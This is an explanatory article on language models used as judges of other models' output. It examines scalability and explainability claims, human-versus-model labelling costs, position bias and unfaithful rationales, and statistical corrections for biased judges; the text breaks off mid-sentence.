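# Scalability and explainability as arguments for using language models as evaluators

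## Model judges and the two arguments for them

A model judge is a language model that grades text, usually text written by another language model. It reads a question and one or more answers, then returns a score, a pass-or-fail verdict, or a preference between two answers. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for "large language model". They use model judges to compare systems, label data, and supply feedback for training new models, work that human raters once did.

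People usually give two arguments together for using language models as judges, though the evidence for them is uneven. The first is scalability: a model can grade far more answers than people can, faster and for less money. The second is explainability: a model judge gives reasons for its verdicts, while a human rater often just clicks a button. A text that gives reasons for a verdict is called a rationale, whether a person or a model wrote it.

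### Why open-ended answers are hard to grade

A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing the answers with a key, but it cannot mark a travel blog post about Hawaii that way because no key could list all the good ones.

For years researchers relied on metrics that count shared words. BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries, score a machine's text by its overlap with a reference text. They cost almost nothing to run, but they fail in simple ways. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of methods for detecting false statements by language models, gives an example. A model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and it replied with a correct twelve-word sentence that names Jane Austen and ends in the year. The reference answer was "1813", so only one word in twelve matches. Precision is 1/12 and recall is 1, which gives a balanced score (F1) of 2/13,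 or about 0.15, below the study's cut-off of 0.3 for a correct answer.

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) examines paragraph-length answers to questions with no single right answer, taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". It uses ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE that scores the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. For a question about shielding electronics, a human-written answer scored 18.6, a random answer to an unrelated question about fast and slow lanes scored 19.4, and a rambling, repetitive machine answer scored 24.8. Human readers, however, preferred the human-written answer to the machine's in 68% and 72% of comparisons in two versions of the test, and the machine's in 14% and 17%.

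Later metrics such as BERTScore use small language models to compare texts, but *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that qualities like helpfulness and fairness are still hard to measure this way. The alternative was human raters, whom most researchers treat as the standard but who are slow and expensive. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents model judges as combining the scalability of an automatic metric with something like an expert's attention to context.

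### What a model judge receives and returns

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three formats for model judges. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, in this paper from 1 to 10. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also includes a model solution for the judge to check answers against.

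One test item shows how the three judging formats differ. The question is how much Benjamin paid for five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct total is $280, but one answer gives $115 and the other $295. In the pairwise format, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, chose $295 and called it correct. Its rationale listed the right subtotals ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295, the figure in the answer it was grading. GPT-4 got $280 when given only the question. A single-answer judge would see one of the two answers and score it. A reference-guided judge would be given the correct total and could reject both.

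GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when given a reference answer. When told to solve the problem first, it made fewer errors than with the ordinary prompt but more than with a reference answer. GPT-4 had written the reference answers itself, in a separate call where it could not see the answers under review.

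Single-answer grading scales better than pairwise comparison. Grading *n* systems takes *n* grades per question, while comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 15 for six systems and 4,950 for a hundred. However, separate scores may miss small differences between two answers, and they may drift when the judge model changes.

In all these prompts, Zheng and colleagues told the judge to write a short explanation and then end with its verdict in a fixed notation that a program can read. A model can also judge without explaining its verdict. Gu and colleagues reprint a pairwise prompt from other researchers that tells the model it need not give a reason.

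### The paired claim and the evidence for it

The pairing of scalability with explainability comes from the same study. In a three-sentence section on the advantages of model judges, Zheng and colleagues name these two benefits. They say that model judges reduce the need for human involvement, which allows scalable benchmarks and fast iteration, and that they provide "not only scores but also explanations, making their outputs interpretable". The section refers to one illustration and no measurement for this last point.

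In the illustration, two chatbots have to explain how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, with three examples. One repeats a phrase about the money supply. The other writes three paragraphs, on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 prefers the longer reply and gives a rationale anyone can follow. The case is easy and the verdict is surely right, but GPT-4 calls the winning reply "relevant and accurate" even though it contains a mistake. The chatbot wrote that interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up when the Fed buys bonds, whereas bond purchases ordinarily push rates down. This is the only example offered for explainability, and a reader who trusted the rationale would have missed the mistake too.

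The evidence for scalability is much more substantial. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up question. They collected answers from six models, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained as an assistant. GPT-4 judged pairs of these answers, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. The study measured agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. The table gives the results for GPT-4 in the pairwise format.

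| | GPT-4 with humans | Humans with each other | Two random judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| First question, ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Follow-up question, ties left out | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Follow-up question, ties counted | 66% | 67% | 33% |

The first row shows the well-known result that GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. This result needs careful reading because it leaves out ties. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, to guard against a preference for whichever answer came first, and recorded a tie whenever GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts. Leaving out ties therefore also leaves out the cases in which GPT-4 was inconsistent, and only 859 of 1,343 votes on the first question remain.

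The human figure may also be too low a bar, as the study's appendix explains. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 1/3, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. The appendix also reports how often individual raters agree with the majority of raters, which it treats as the upper limit for any judge. On the first question, without ties, that limit is 90%, slightly above GPT-4's 85%.

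Agreement also depended heavily on the gap in quality between the systems compared, rising from about 70% for similar systems to nearly 100% for very different ones. Including a weak base model therefore makes judging easier. A second test, on 3,000 votes by visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena, gave similar results. GPT-4 agreed with humans 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included.

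These 2023 results cover the version of GPT-4 available that spring and chatbots from the same period. They supported the claim that a model judge could work, but they don't show how accurate any particular judge in use now is.

### What each argument claims

The scalability argument claims that a model's verdict costs less than a person's, arrives sooner, and is good enough to replace a human label, meaning a person's verdict used as the reference. The last claim matters most, because a coin toss is also cheaper and faster, even more so than any model, yet it agrees with people only half the time by the measure used in the table.

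Researchers dispute whether agreement with human labels is enough to validate a model judge. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) divide the usual case for model judges into four assumptions: that they can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they save money. They largely accept the last assumption. Their main objection is that agreement with human labels is good evidence only if the labels are sound, and researchers often collect them with vague instructions and shifting definitions. Their example is SummEval, a collection of human ratings of summaries that many studies use to validate model judges. Its raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 and saw five summaries at a time. Later studies asked model judges for scores on scales from 1–3 to 1–100, with different definitions of fluency or none, and then correlated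 those scores with the human ratings.

Grading more answers does not correct a judge that errs in a consistent direction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) repeats the claim that model judges cost little and allow rapid iteration, but adds that most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and only a fifth of a system's answers are good. The measured pass rate will be about 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 34%, whether the judge grades a thousand answers or a million, while the true rate is 20%.

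The explainability argument also contains three claims, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is that writing reasons improves the verdict, which researchers can test by comparing verdicts with and without a rationale against human labels. The second is that the reasons help the reader, for instance to catch a bad grade, and testing that requires readers. The third is that the reasons reveal how the judge reached the grade. Neither of the other tests can establish this, because it is a claim about a process inside the model. Writing a rationale could make the verdict more accurate even if the rationale omits what decided it. Some MT-bench raters changed their votes after reading GPT-4's rationale, but a rationale could persuade people without describing anything that happened in the model.

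Much of the literature does not distinguish the three. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists an explanation as one of a judge's three possible outputs, along with the verdict and suggestions for improvement, and states that it lets users understand the judge's decision-making. Other researchers count opacity among the weaknesses of model judges. *Relative Bias* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2025) criticizes the judge as a black box whose logic is hard to trace, but also asks its own judge to justify each score so that its decisions are as explainable as possible. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) cites a review of 49 studies of automated assessment, which found that agreement with human evaluators was often high but that problems of transparency remained unsolved. *CDRRM* (2026), which also calls model judges scalable and cost-effective,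 argues for tying them to explicit written criteria because their verdicts are unstable and open to bias.

These positions can be reconciled because a model judge is explainable in the sense that it produces an explanation, and opaque in the sense that nobody can tell from its internal computation why it gave the grade. The value of the explanation depends on how accurately it reflects that computation. Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed studies in which judges explain their grades and found that none had tested this. The studies either checked only whether the explanations were coherent or stable, or did not check them at all.

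### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which predates model judges, distinguishes between faithful and plausible explanations. Applied to judges, a rationale is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the verdict, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's output is wrong.

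Zheng and colleagues give an example of rationales that are convincing but may not be faithful to how the model reached its verdict. GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, once in each order. Both times it chose the answer that came first and called it more detailed, citing A's advice on dress and language in one run and B's advice on titles and eye contact in the other. Both rationales cite advice that is in the answers, and either would satisfy a reader who saw it alone, but neither mentions order, the only thing that changed between the runs. One flip could be chance, since these models do not always give the same output twice. But in a wider test on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 favoured the first position in 30% of cases and the second in 5%, so order does affect its verdicts. The rationale "I chose A because it came first" might have been faithful, but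 no reader would have accepted it as grounds for a grade.

Readers cannot tell whether a rationale is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who already knew how the model had reached its output would not need an explanation, so human ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. A rationale can also improve readers' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in its input when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon get better at telling good outputs from bad, even though none of the highlights would show what the model had relied on.

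They also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary with the model, the task and the kind of input. A method might be faithful enough to rely on for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions.

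## What human and model verdicts cost

The scalability argument begins with price. Human raters charge for their time, while the companies that run language models usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). Published comparisons tend to leave out the extra costs on each side, so it helps to write out both bills in full.

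### The two bills

A set of human verdicts costs

*items × raters per item × minutes per verdict × pay per minute,*

plus recruiting, training, review and rejected work. A set of model verdicts costs

*items × calls per item × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price),*

plus prompt design and validation. Validation means collecting human labels for a sample of the items and comparing the judge's verdicts with them.

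Human overheads grow with the size of the job because more labels need more review. For a model judge, preparing a prompt and a validation sample costs about the same whether the judge then grades a thousand answers or a million. Comparisons based only on the price of a single verdict therefore make the model look cheaper than it is on small jobs, where validation can cost more than all the judge's grading, but they are nearly accurate on large ones.

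### What people cost

Human verdicts cost least when the texts are short and need no special training to read. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid six German speakers £9 an hour, through the recruitment site Prolific, to decide whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The median comment in their collection had 14 words. The six made 8,150 judgements on 5,000 comments in 26 paid hours, or one every 11 to 12 seconds. The bill came to $416, or $0.083 per comment, and a quarter of it was Prolific's fee.

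Other crowd work costs several times more. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a study of wrong labels in published datasets, paid $572 for 1,200 labels on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, including two small pilots, or about $0.48 a label. Workers finished each batch within hours, but someone then had to review it, and rejected items went back to workers for about five rounds. The $572 covers the platform's charges but not the reviewers' time.

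Comparing two long answers takes far longer. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid raters an average of $25 an hour and recorded 12 minutes per comparison, so each comparison cost $5. The rater read a question and two answers, checked facts where necessary, and gave a verdict and a written reason on each of five criteria. The reasons averaged about 30 words each, or roughly 150 words per comparison. The overheads in the formula apply here too. Each of the 15 raters first worked through five training examples, a second person reviewed the submissions, and the raters rejected 245 of the 2,450 comparisons as unusable. If each rejected comparison took 12 minutes, together they added $1,225.

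Expert pay varies widely. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of how well legal chatbots question laypeople, hired two Chinese law graduates with master's degrees at $15 an hour. They spent 15 hours each checking 800 draft consultations for missing facts, which comes to $0.56 a consultation. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists when estimating what it costs to check a medical judge. The rate comes from *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), for which 13 oncologists spent more than 130 hours tracing 121 lung cancer cases through the official treatment guidelines. At $500 an hour, that is about $65,000, or $540 a case. These oncologists were writing reference answers, which is slower than grading an existing answer.

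| Work | Pay per hour | Human time per item | Cost per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a short comment | £9 (about $12) | 19 seconds | $0.083 | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Check a legal consultation | $15 | 2¼ minutes | $0.56 | *LexPilot* |
| Compare two answers on five criteria, with reasons | $25 | 12 minutes | $5 | Mikhailov and colleagues |
| Rate the safety of a medical text | $500 (assumed) | 5 minutes (assumed) | $42 | *Metric Match* |
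| Trace a cancer case through guidelines | up to $500 | over an hour | up to about $540 | *CancerGUIDE* |

Between the first row and the last, pay rises about fortyfold and time about two-hundredfold. Expert labels for difficult items are expensive mainly because the items take so long to judge, though people often attribute the price to what experts earn. The cost of a model's verdict also grows with the length of the item, but much less steeply. At $4 per million input tokens, reading a 20,000-token patient file costs eight cents. The saving per verdict is therefore largest in fields like medicine, where a wrong verdict also does the most harm and the human labels needed to check the model are the most expensive.

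### Why one study reports both a tenfold and a far larger gap

Hakimi and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 label 25,974 comments using the same two questions the human raters had answered. They used OpenAI's batch service, which returns results later at a lower price, and paid $28, or about $0.001 a comment. Per label, the humans cost 77 times as much. However, the study's headline claim is that the model did the job at "roughly one-tenth the cost".

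The researchers wanted labels to train a small program to spot hostile comments, so they compared the total cost of two training sets, 3,800 human labels for $316 and about 25,000 model labels for $28. When they bought only 3,800 labels from GPT-5.2, they paid $4.10 and got a program about as good as the one trained on human labels. With 25,000, they got a better program in three of four versions, but the human labels gave a better result in the fourth. The tenfold saving is smaller than the saving per label because the model-labeled set was six and a half times as large.

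Neither ratio includes the human labels used to show that the model was good enough. Three or six people labelled each of the 1,200 comments set aside as a test, so this small part of the collection took 4,350 of the 8,150 human judgements. Hakimi and colleagues spread their costs evenly over the comments, which hides the test set's share. If the $416 is split in proportion to judgements instead, the test set cost about $222 and the human training labels about $194. A researcher who replaced the training labels with GPT-5.2's would still need the test set. The total would be about $250 instead of $416, a saving of 40%, which is far less than the ratio of 77 to 1 suggests.

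The saving grows with the number of comments. Labelling all 277,902 German comments the researchers had collected would cost about $300 with GPT-5.2 and about $14,000 with one human judgement each. The test set would still cost $222, which is small compared with the saving. The researchers describe their prices as a snapshot from late 2025, but they expect the gap to last because it comes from how fast a model works, not from a temporary discount.

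Other published ratios need the same care. Hakimi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gilardi and colleagues in which ChatGPT labelled text for about a thirtieth of the price of crowd workers. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* estimates that models are 100 to 1,000 times more cost-effective than people. Its figures give about $4.50 for one run of GPT-4, evidently over all 400 items, and $572 for three human labels per item. One human label per item would have cost about $191, which is 42 times GPT-4's price and over 1,200 times the $0.15 price of a run of PaLM 2, a cheaper Google model. The ratio depends more on the choice of model and the number of raters than on any general difference between people and machines.

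### What raises a judge's bill

The price of a single short call is a poor guide to the price of a careful judgement, because most standard remedies for a judge's weaknesses add calls or tokens.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders doubles the cost, but it guards against the preference for the first answer that Zheng and colleagues found in GPT-4. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, tried thousands of judges with and without this step and found that averaging the two orders improved agreement with people.

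Other ways of adding model calls help less. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges that assessed all five criteria in one call with judges that made a separate call for each, reading the same question and answers five times. When the judges gave verdicts without reasons, separate calls had little average effect on agreement with human raters. The researchers also let panels of five, nine and twelve judges vote. No panel did better than the best single judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the extra calls would not have helped anyone who already knew which judge was best.

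Few-shot prompts, which include worked examples of good verdicts, lengthen every call. In 2023 they made Zheng and colleagues' calls to GPT-4 four times as expensive, and the researchers left them out of their standard prompt. *MythTriage* (2025) looked for eight myths about opioid addiction in 164,085 videos, and used a separate call to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with examples, for each myth. An average call contained 6,067 input tokens and 144 output tokens, and cost 1.7 cents. At eight calls per video, the total came to an estimated $21,790.

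Clinical experts needed about three minutes per video, so the same job would take one expert about 8,200 hours. *MythTriage* prices those hours at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, as a lower bound, and gets about $59,500. At that rate, the experts would cost less than three times as much as the model. Clinicians earn more than the minimum wage, and at the $25 an hour paid to the *PRIMEAPE* raters, the human bill would be $205,000. But long prompts and repeated calls removed much of the cost advantage that a short prompt would have had.

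Output tokens cost more than input tokens, often four or five times as much, so a judge that writes long responses can be expensive. Many recent models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer, and providers bill for it as output even when the user never sees it. Salinas and colleagues point out that making a judge reason at length or answer the question itself first may help, but spending the same money on a larger model might help more.

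Long transcripts cost more to read. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, can leave a record of hundreds of thousands of tokens. At $4 per million input tokens, having a judge model read a 200,000-token record once costs 80 cents, excluding its output. Grading ten criteria in ten separate calls costs $8, more than the human price of a *PRIMEAPE* comparison, unless the provider discounts repeated text. A person would need hours to read such a record, so the model would probably still be cheaper, though its verdict would not be almost free.

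Some model output also has to be discarded. Mikhailov and colleagues could extract a verdict from close to 100% of the strongest models' outputs, but from only 63% of those of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. At that rate a usable verdict costs about 1.6 times the price of a call. Failures can be more expensive when a model reasons before it answers. Hakimi and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5, a model anyone can download, on their own machines with reasoning switched on. In 136 cases it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens without giving a label, using 2.2 million tokens in total.

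### One job priced both ways

By the *PRIMEAPE* figures, 2,205 comparisons at $5 each take 441 hours and cost $11,025 in wages. A model judge might read 1,500 tokens per call (the instructions, the question and both answers), judge each pair in both orders, and cost $4 per million input tokens. These are round figures for illustration, and prices differ widely between models. The judge would make 4,410 calls and read 6.6 million tokens, which would cost $26.46. Its output would cost extra, at an illustrative $20 per million tokens.

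| What the judge does | Reading | Writing | Total | Human wages as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order, verdict only (10 tokens) | $13.23 | $0.44 | $14 | about 800 |
| Both orders, verdict only | $26.46 | $0.88 | $27 | about 400 |
| Both orders, 200-token rationale | $26.46 | $17.64 | $44 | 250 |
| Both orders, the rationale and 4,000 tokens of reasoning | $26.46 | $370.44 | $397 | 28 |

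A 200-token rationale from a model, about 150 words of English, costs 0.4 cents, so rationales in both orders add less than one cent per comparison. When a human rater writes reasons of that length, they take up a good part of the 12 minutes. If writing them took a third of that time, it would account for $1.67 of the $5. This difference helps explain why people so often combine the scalability and explainability arguments for model judges, though it doesn't show how useful the reasons are.

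Long reasoning makes up almost nine-tenths of the bill in the last row and raises the total ninefold. Human wages are still 28 times higher, so price will seldom decide the choice between a person and a reasoning model. The extra cost matters more when choosing between model judges, because $397 would also pay for about nine passes with the shorter rationale, or for one such pass with a model that costs nine times as much per token.

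The example understates the model's cost in some respects. Hindi and Yoruba, two of the seven languages in *PRIMEAPE*, usually break into more tokens than English does for the same content. The table also leaves out validation. Having people label 200 comparisons to check the judge would cost $1,000, more than twice the price of the most expensive judge in the table.

### What it costs to choose a judge and check it

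Someone has to pick the judge model, write the prompt and choose the format of the verdict, and these choices affect the results. Salinas and colleagues searched through them systematically, combining 80 prompts, 7 models, 4 settings for how random the output is, and the choice of showing the answers in one order or two, which gives 4,480 possible judges.

The usual way to test a judge is to let it grade the answers of many chatbots and see whether its ranking matches one based on human votes. Grading one chatbot on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, a common test set, cost about $24. The researchers estimate that testing 4,480 judges this way on 20 chatbots would cost about $2.2 million. Their own search cost $2,100. They compared each judge's individual verdicts with human votes on the same pairs of answers, which takes far fewer verdicts to distinguish two judges than comparing rankings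 does. They also dropped weak candidates early. All 4,480 judges graded 400 pairs, the best 1,200 graded 1,200 pairs, and the best 400 of those graded the full 3,548. In total, the judges gave 4.65 million verdicts, each taking 0.6 seconds on a graphics processor rented for $2.79 an hour.

Only part of the thousandfold saving claimed in the paper's title comes from its methods. The usual method would need about 72 million verdicts, roughly 15 times as many as the search used. The remaining factor of about 65 comes from the price of a verdict, which was three cents in the AlpacaEval estimate and less than a twentieth of a cent in the search. The search used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented hardware, whereas the estimate for the usual method assumes a commercial model's price. With the cheaper models, the usual method would have cost about $34,000, which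 is still 15 times as much as the search but might be within a research group's budget.

The search also showed that an expensive judge is not necessarily a good one. On 3,000 test pairs, with ties counted, random verdicts agreed with people 33% of the time, and always picking the longer answer reached 42%. JudgeLM-7B, a model other researchers had trained specially for judging, also reached 42%, at $8.60 per thousand verdicts. The largest judge from the search reached 49% at $0.48, and a rival prompt run on a small OpenAI model reached 50% at $1.20. These figures are all low, partly because the researchers counted ties and kept only demanding questions.

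The researchers took their human labels from an existing public set of votes on chatbot answers, using 3,548 pairs for the search and 3,000 for the test. At $5 per pair, labels for all 6,548 would have cost almost $33,000, or 15 times as much as the search. A team whose task has no such public collection has to buy its own labels or choose a judge with much less evidence.

*Metric Match* estimates the cost of these labels with the same formula used for human verdicts, number of labels × time × hourly rate. It applies the formula to a set of medical texts that raters had graded for safety, assuming five minutes per label and $500 an hour, or $41.67 per label. With a better way of choosing which texts the doctors should read, 25 labels gave as accurate an estimate of the judge's reliability as 50 random ones, saving $1,041.67. The hourly rate is the oncologists' maximum applied to a different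 task, so the true saving could be much smaller. At that rate, 25 labels would cost more than twice as much as all the reasoning in the worked example. The paper remarks that checking a judge runs into the same scalability problem that judges are meant to solve.

A short calculation shows when a model judge pays for itself. Let *h* be the price of a human verdict, *m* the price of a model verdict and *V* the number of human labels needed for validation. Human grading of *n* items costs *nh*, and model grading costs *Vh* + *nm*. The model is cheaper when

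*n* > *V* × *h* / (*h* − *m*).

If validation requires 200 human labels at $5 each, a model judge that costs two cents per comparison, as with the short rationale, becomes cheaper than human labeling at 201 items. A judge that reasons at length and costs 18 cents becomes cheaper at 208. The ninefold difference in price moves the break-even point by only seven items because that point stays close to *V* as long as *m* is much smaller than *h*. A model judge therefore saves money once the job is larger than the set of human labels needed to check it. If three people label each validation item, *V* triples. The savings depend much less on token prices than on how many human labels the judge still needs.

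### Speed and repeated use

Speed matters as well as price, since someone testing a new prompt may want to know by the evening whether it works. The 441 hours of *PRIMEAPE* comparisons amount to about 29 hours for each of the 15 raters, most of a working week, before anyone reviews the results. A model can handle many comparisons at once because none depends on the others. In *MythTriage*, GPT-4o took 3.4 seconds per call, or 27 seconds for the eight calls about one video. Processing the whole collection one video at a time would take 52 days, but running a hundred calls at once would reduce that to about half a day.

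How much time a language model saves depends on whether a person still has to check its work. *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023) compared two ways of marking up medical documents. In the first, one person marked up the document in 17.6 minutes and another corrected it in 9.1. In the second, a language model produced the draft and a person corrected it in 11.3 minutes. This cut human time by 57.6%, while quality fell by about one percent. Compared with one person working without a corrector, the saving is only 36%. Correcting the model's draft also took longer than correcting a human one. The study covered markup, not grading, but checking a model judge's verdicts is much the same kind of work.

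The reported savings are larger when no person takes part in the evaluation. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues in which a model judge cut the time needed to evaluate clinical documents by 96% compared with human experts. Like the price of a verdict, this figure leaves out the time people spent establishing that the judge was good enough. Azamnouri and colleagues themselves used a model as a third annotator alongside two people, to catch requirements that job advertisements only hint at. This may improve the result, but it adds the cost of the model to the cost of the human annotators.

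Speed also makes it easier to fix rating instructions, which often turn out to be unclear only after the raters have started. Hakimi and colleagues first asked people a single broad question about each comment and found very low agreement, so they split it into two. Such a change means paying human raters again for all the affected labels, whereas rerunning GPT-5.2 on all 25,974 comments costs another $28. Hakimi and colleagues also note that a model can read thousands of hateful comments without psychological harm to a worker, a benefit that price comparisons don't include.

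Model judges are also cheap to use repeatedly, which may be the bigger advantage for people who build models. Human verdicts on one chatbot's answers don't directly measure the next chatbot, which writes different answers. A developer who tests 20 versions on the 805 AlpacaEval questions pays about $480 at the $24 price, while human raters at $5 a comparison would charge $80,500. Training a model on a judge's verdicts takes even more comparisons. A million would cost $20,000 with the two-cent judge from the worked example and $5 million with people, who would need 200,000 hours. No one would hire people for a job of that size, so the model judge isn't replacing human raters there.

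Repeated use has its own costs, however. Salinas and colleagues warn that a commercial judge may become more expensive or disappear, so that new scores can no longer be compared with earlier ones. A validation result also applies only to the model and prompt that were tested. If the developer changes either, the old human labels can be reused as long as the answers are the same, and checking the new judge requires only another run. If the systems under test begin to write a different kind of answer, someone has to pay people to label the new answers.

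## How many human labels a judge can replace

The break-even calculation assumes that a judge can work alone once people have checked it. Many judges are not good enough for that, so people have to keep labelling some of the answers to correct the judge's errors. The saving depends on how many human labels the judge's verdicts can replace. In published tests the saving is usually less than half, even though a model verdict can cost hundreds of times less than a human one.

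### Random error and bias

Suppose a judge passes 60% of a chatbot's answers when the true pass rate is 50%. Part of the gap may be random error, because another sample of questions would have given a slightly different result. The margin for this error, at 95% confidence, falls from about 10 points with 100 verdicts to about a tenth of a point with a million. The rest of the gap is bias, which more verdicts don't reduce, as with the lenient judge that reported 34% instead of 20%.

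The bias of a pass-or-fail judge depends on its sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it fails. The judge passes most of the good answers and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

*observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).*

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a true rate of 50%, the judge passes 45% of the answers correctly and 15% wrongly, which makes 60%. Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction:

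*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).*

In this example, the formula gives 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. People label a sample of answers that the judge has also graded, called a calibration set, and comparing their labels with the judge's grades gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

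The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin toss. If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, it scales the true difference between their pass rates by *J*. With a *J* of 0.6, systems that truly differ by 10 points will appear 6 points apart. This judge overrates systems with true pass rates below 75% and underrates those above.

Dividing by *J* magnifies any error in the other numbers, especially when the judge is weak. At a *J* of 0.1, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. The calibration set adds its own error. Suppose people label 100 of the chatbot's answers, and half of them are good. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected rate would have a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of about 6.5 points. The pass rate among the 100 human labels alone has a standard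 error of 5 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a similar warning from epidemiology that the corrected figure can be further from the truth on average than the raw one.

### When the judge errs differently on two systems

The correction would save many more labels if one calibration set could serve for every system the judge grades. That works only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on all of them.

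Suppose system A answers 60% of questions correctly and system B only 50%. The judge passes 90% of the correct answers from both, but it catches 80% of A's wrong answers and only half of B's, because B's sound more convincing. It therefore passes 62% of A's answers and 70% of B's, so the worse system appears to lead by 8 points. Correcting both results with the error rates measured on A gives the right rate for A, 60%, but raises B's to 71%, which widens its false lead to 11 points.

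Fiedler found this failure in real data. He had two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, grade two smaller models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. In biology, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 on the answers of Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on those of Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 4 31B had values of 0.18 and 0.53. A correction that used the same error rates for both models could confidently rank the wrong one higher. The problem was smaller in maths, where Gemma 4 31B had nearly the same *J* on both models, 0.64 and 0.67. But even there, the models' true scores differed by only 0.3 points, while Mistral Large's raw verdicts showed a gap of 4.6 points in the other direction.

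Fiedler also simulated a weak judge comparing two systems whose true scores were five points apart. The judge started with a *J* of 0.3 on one system, and he made it increasingly accurate on the better system. By the time the two values of *J* differed by 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw verdicts.

He recommends estimating *J* separately for each system before applying the same correction across systems. This requires human labels for every system, which removes much of the expected reduction in labeling, at least until the evaluator has shown that the judge's error rates are stable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, and one version of its method lets them vary between kinds of output.

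### Combining the two sources

A safer method uses human labels to measure the judge's bias on the system under test. The judge grades all *N* of the system's answers, and people label *n* of them, chosen at random. To get the estimate, take the judge's average over all *N* answers, add the human average on the *n* labelled answers, and subtract the judge's average on those same *n*. If the judge passes 60% overall, but people pass 49% of the labelled answers and the judge passes 58% of them, the estimate is 60 + 49 − 58, or 51%. The estimate is unbiased however badly the judge errs, because the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers it graded.

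Statisticians call a cheap, related measurement used this way a control variate. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied the method to metrics such as ROUGE. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023, is a more general framework. Its refined version, PPI++, also gives the judge a weight, which is small for a poor judge and zero for a useless one.

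The precision of the result depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels across the answers of one system. Each human label can be split into a part that the judge's verdict predicts and a remainder that it does not. The predictable part makes up a share ρ² of the labels' variance, and the evaluator can average it over all *N* answers. The remainder is known only for the *n* answers that people labelled. With the best weight, therefore,

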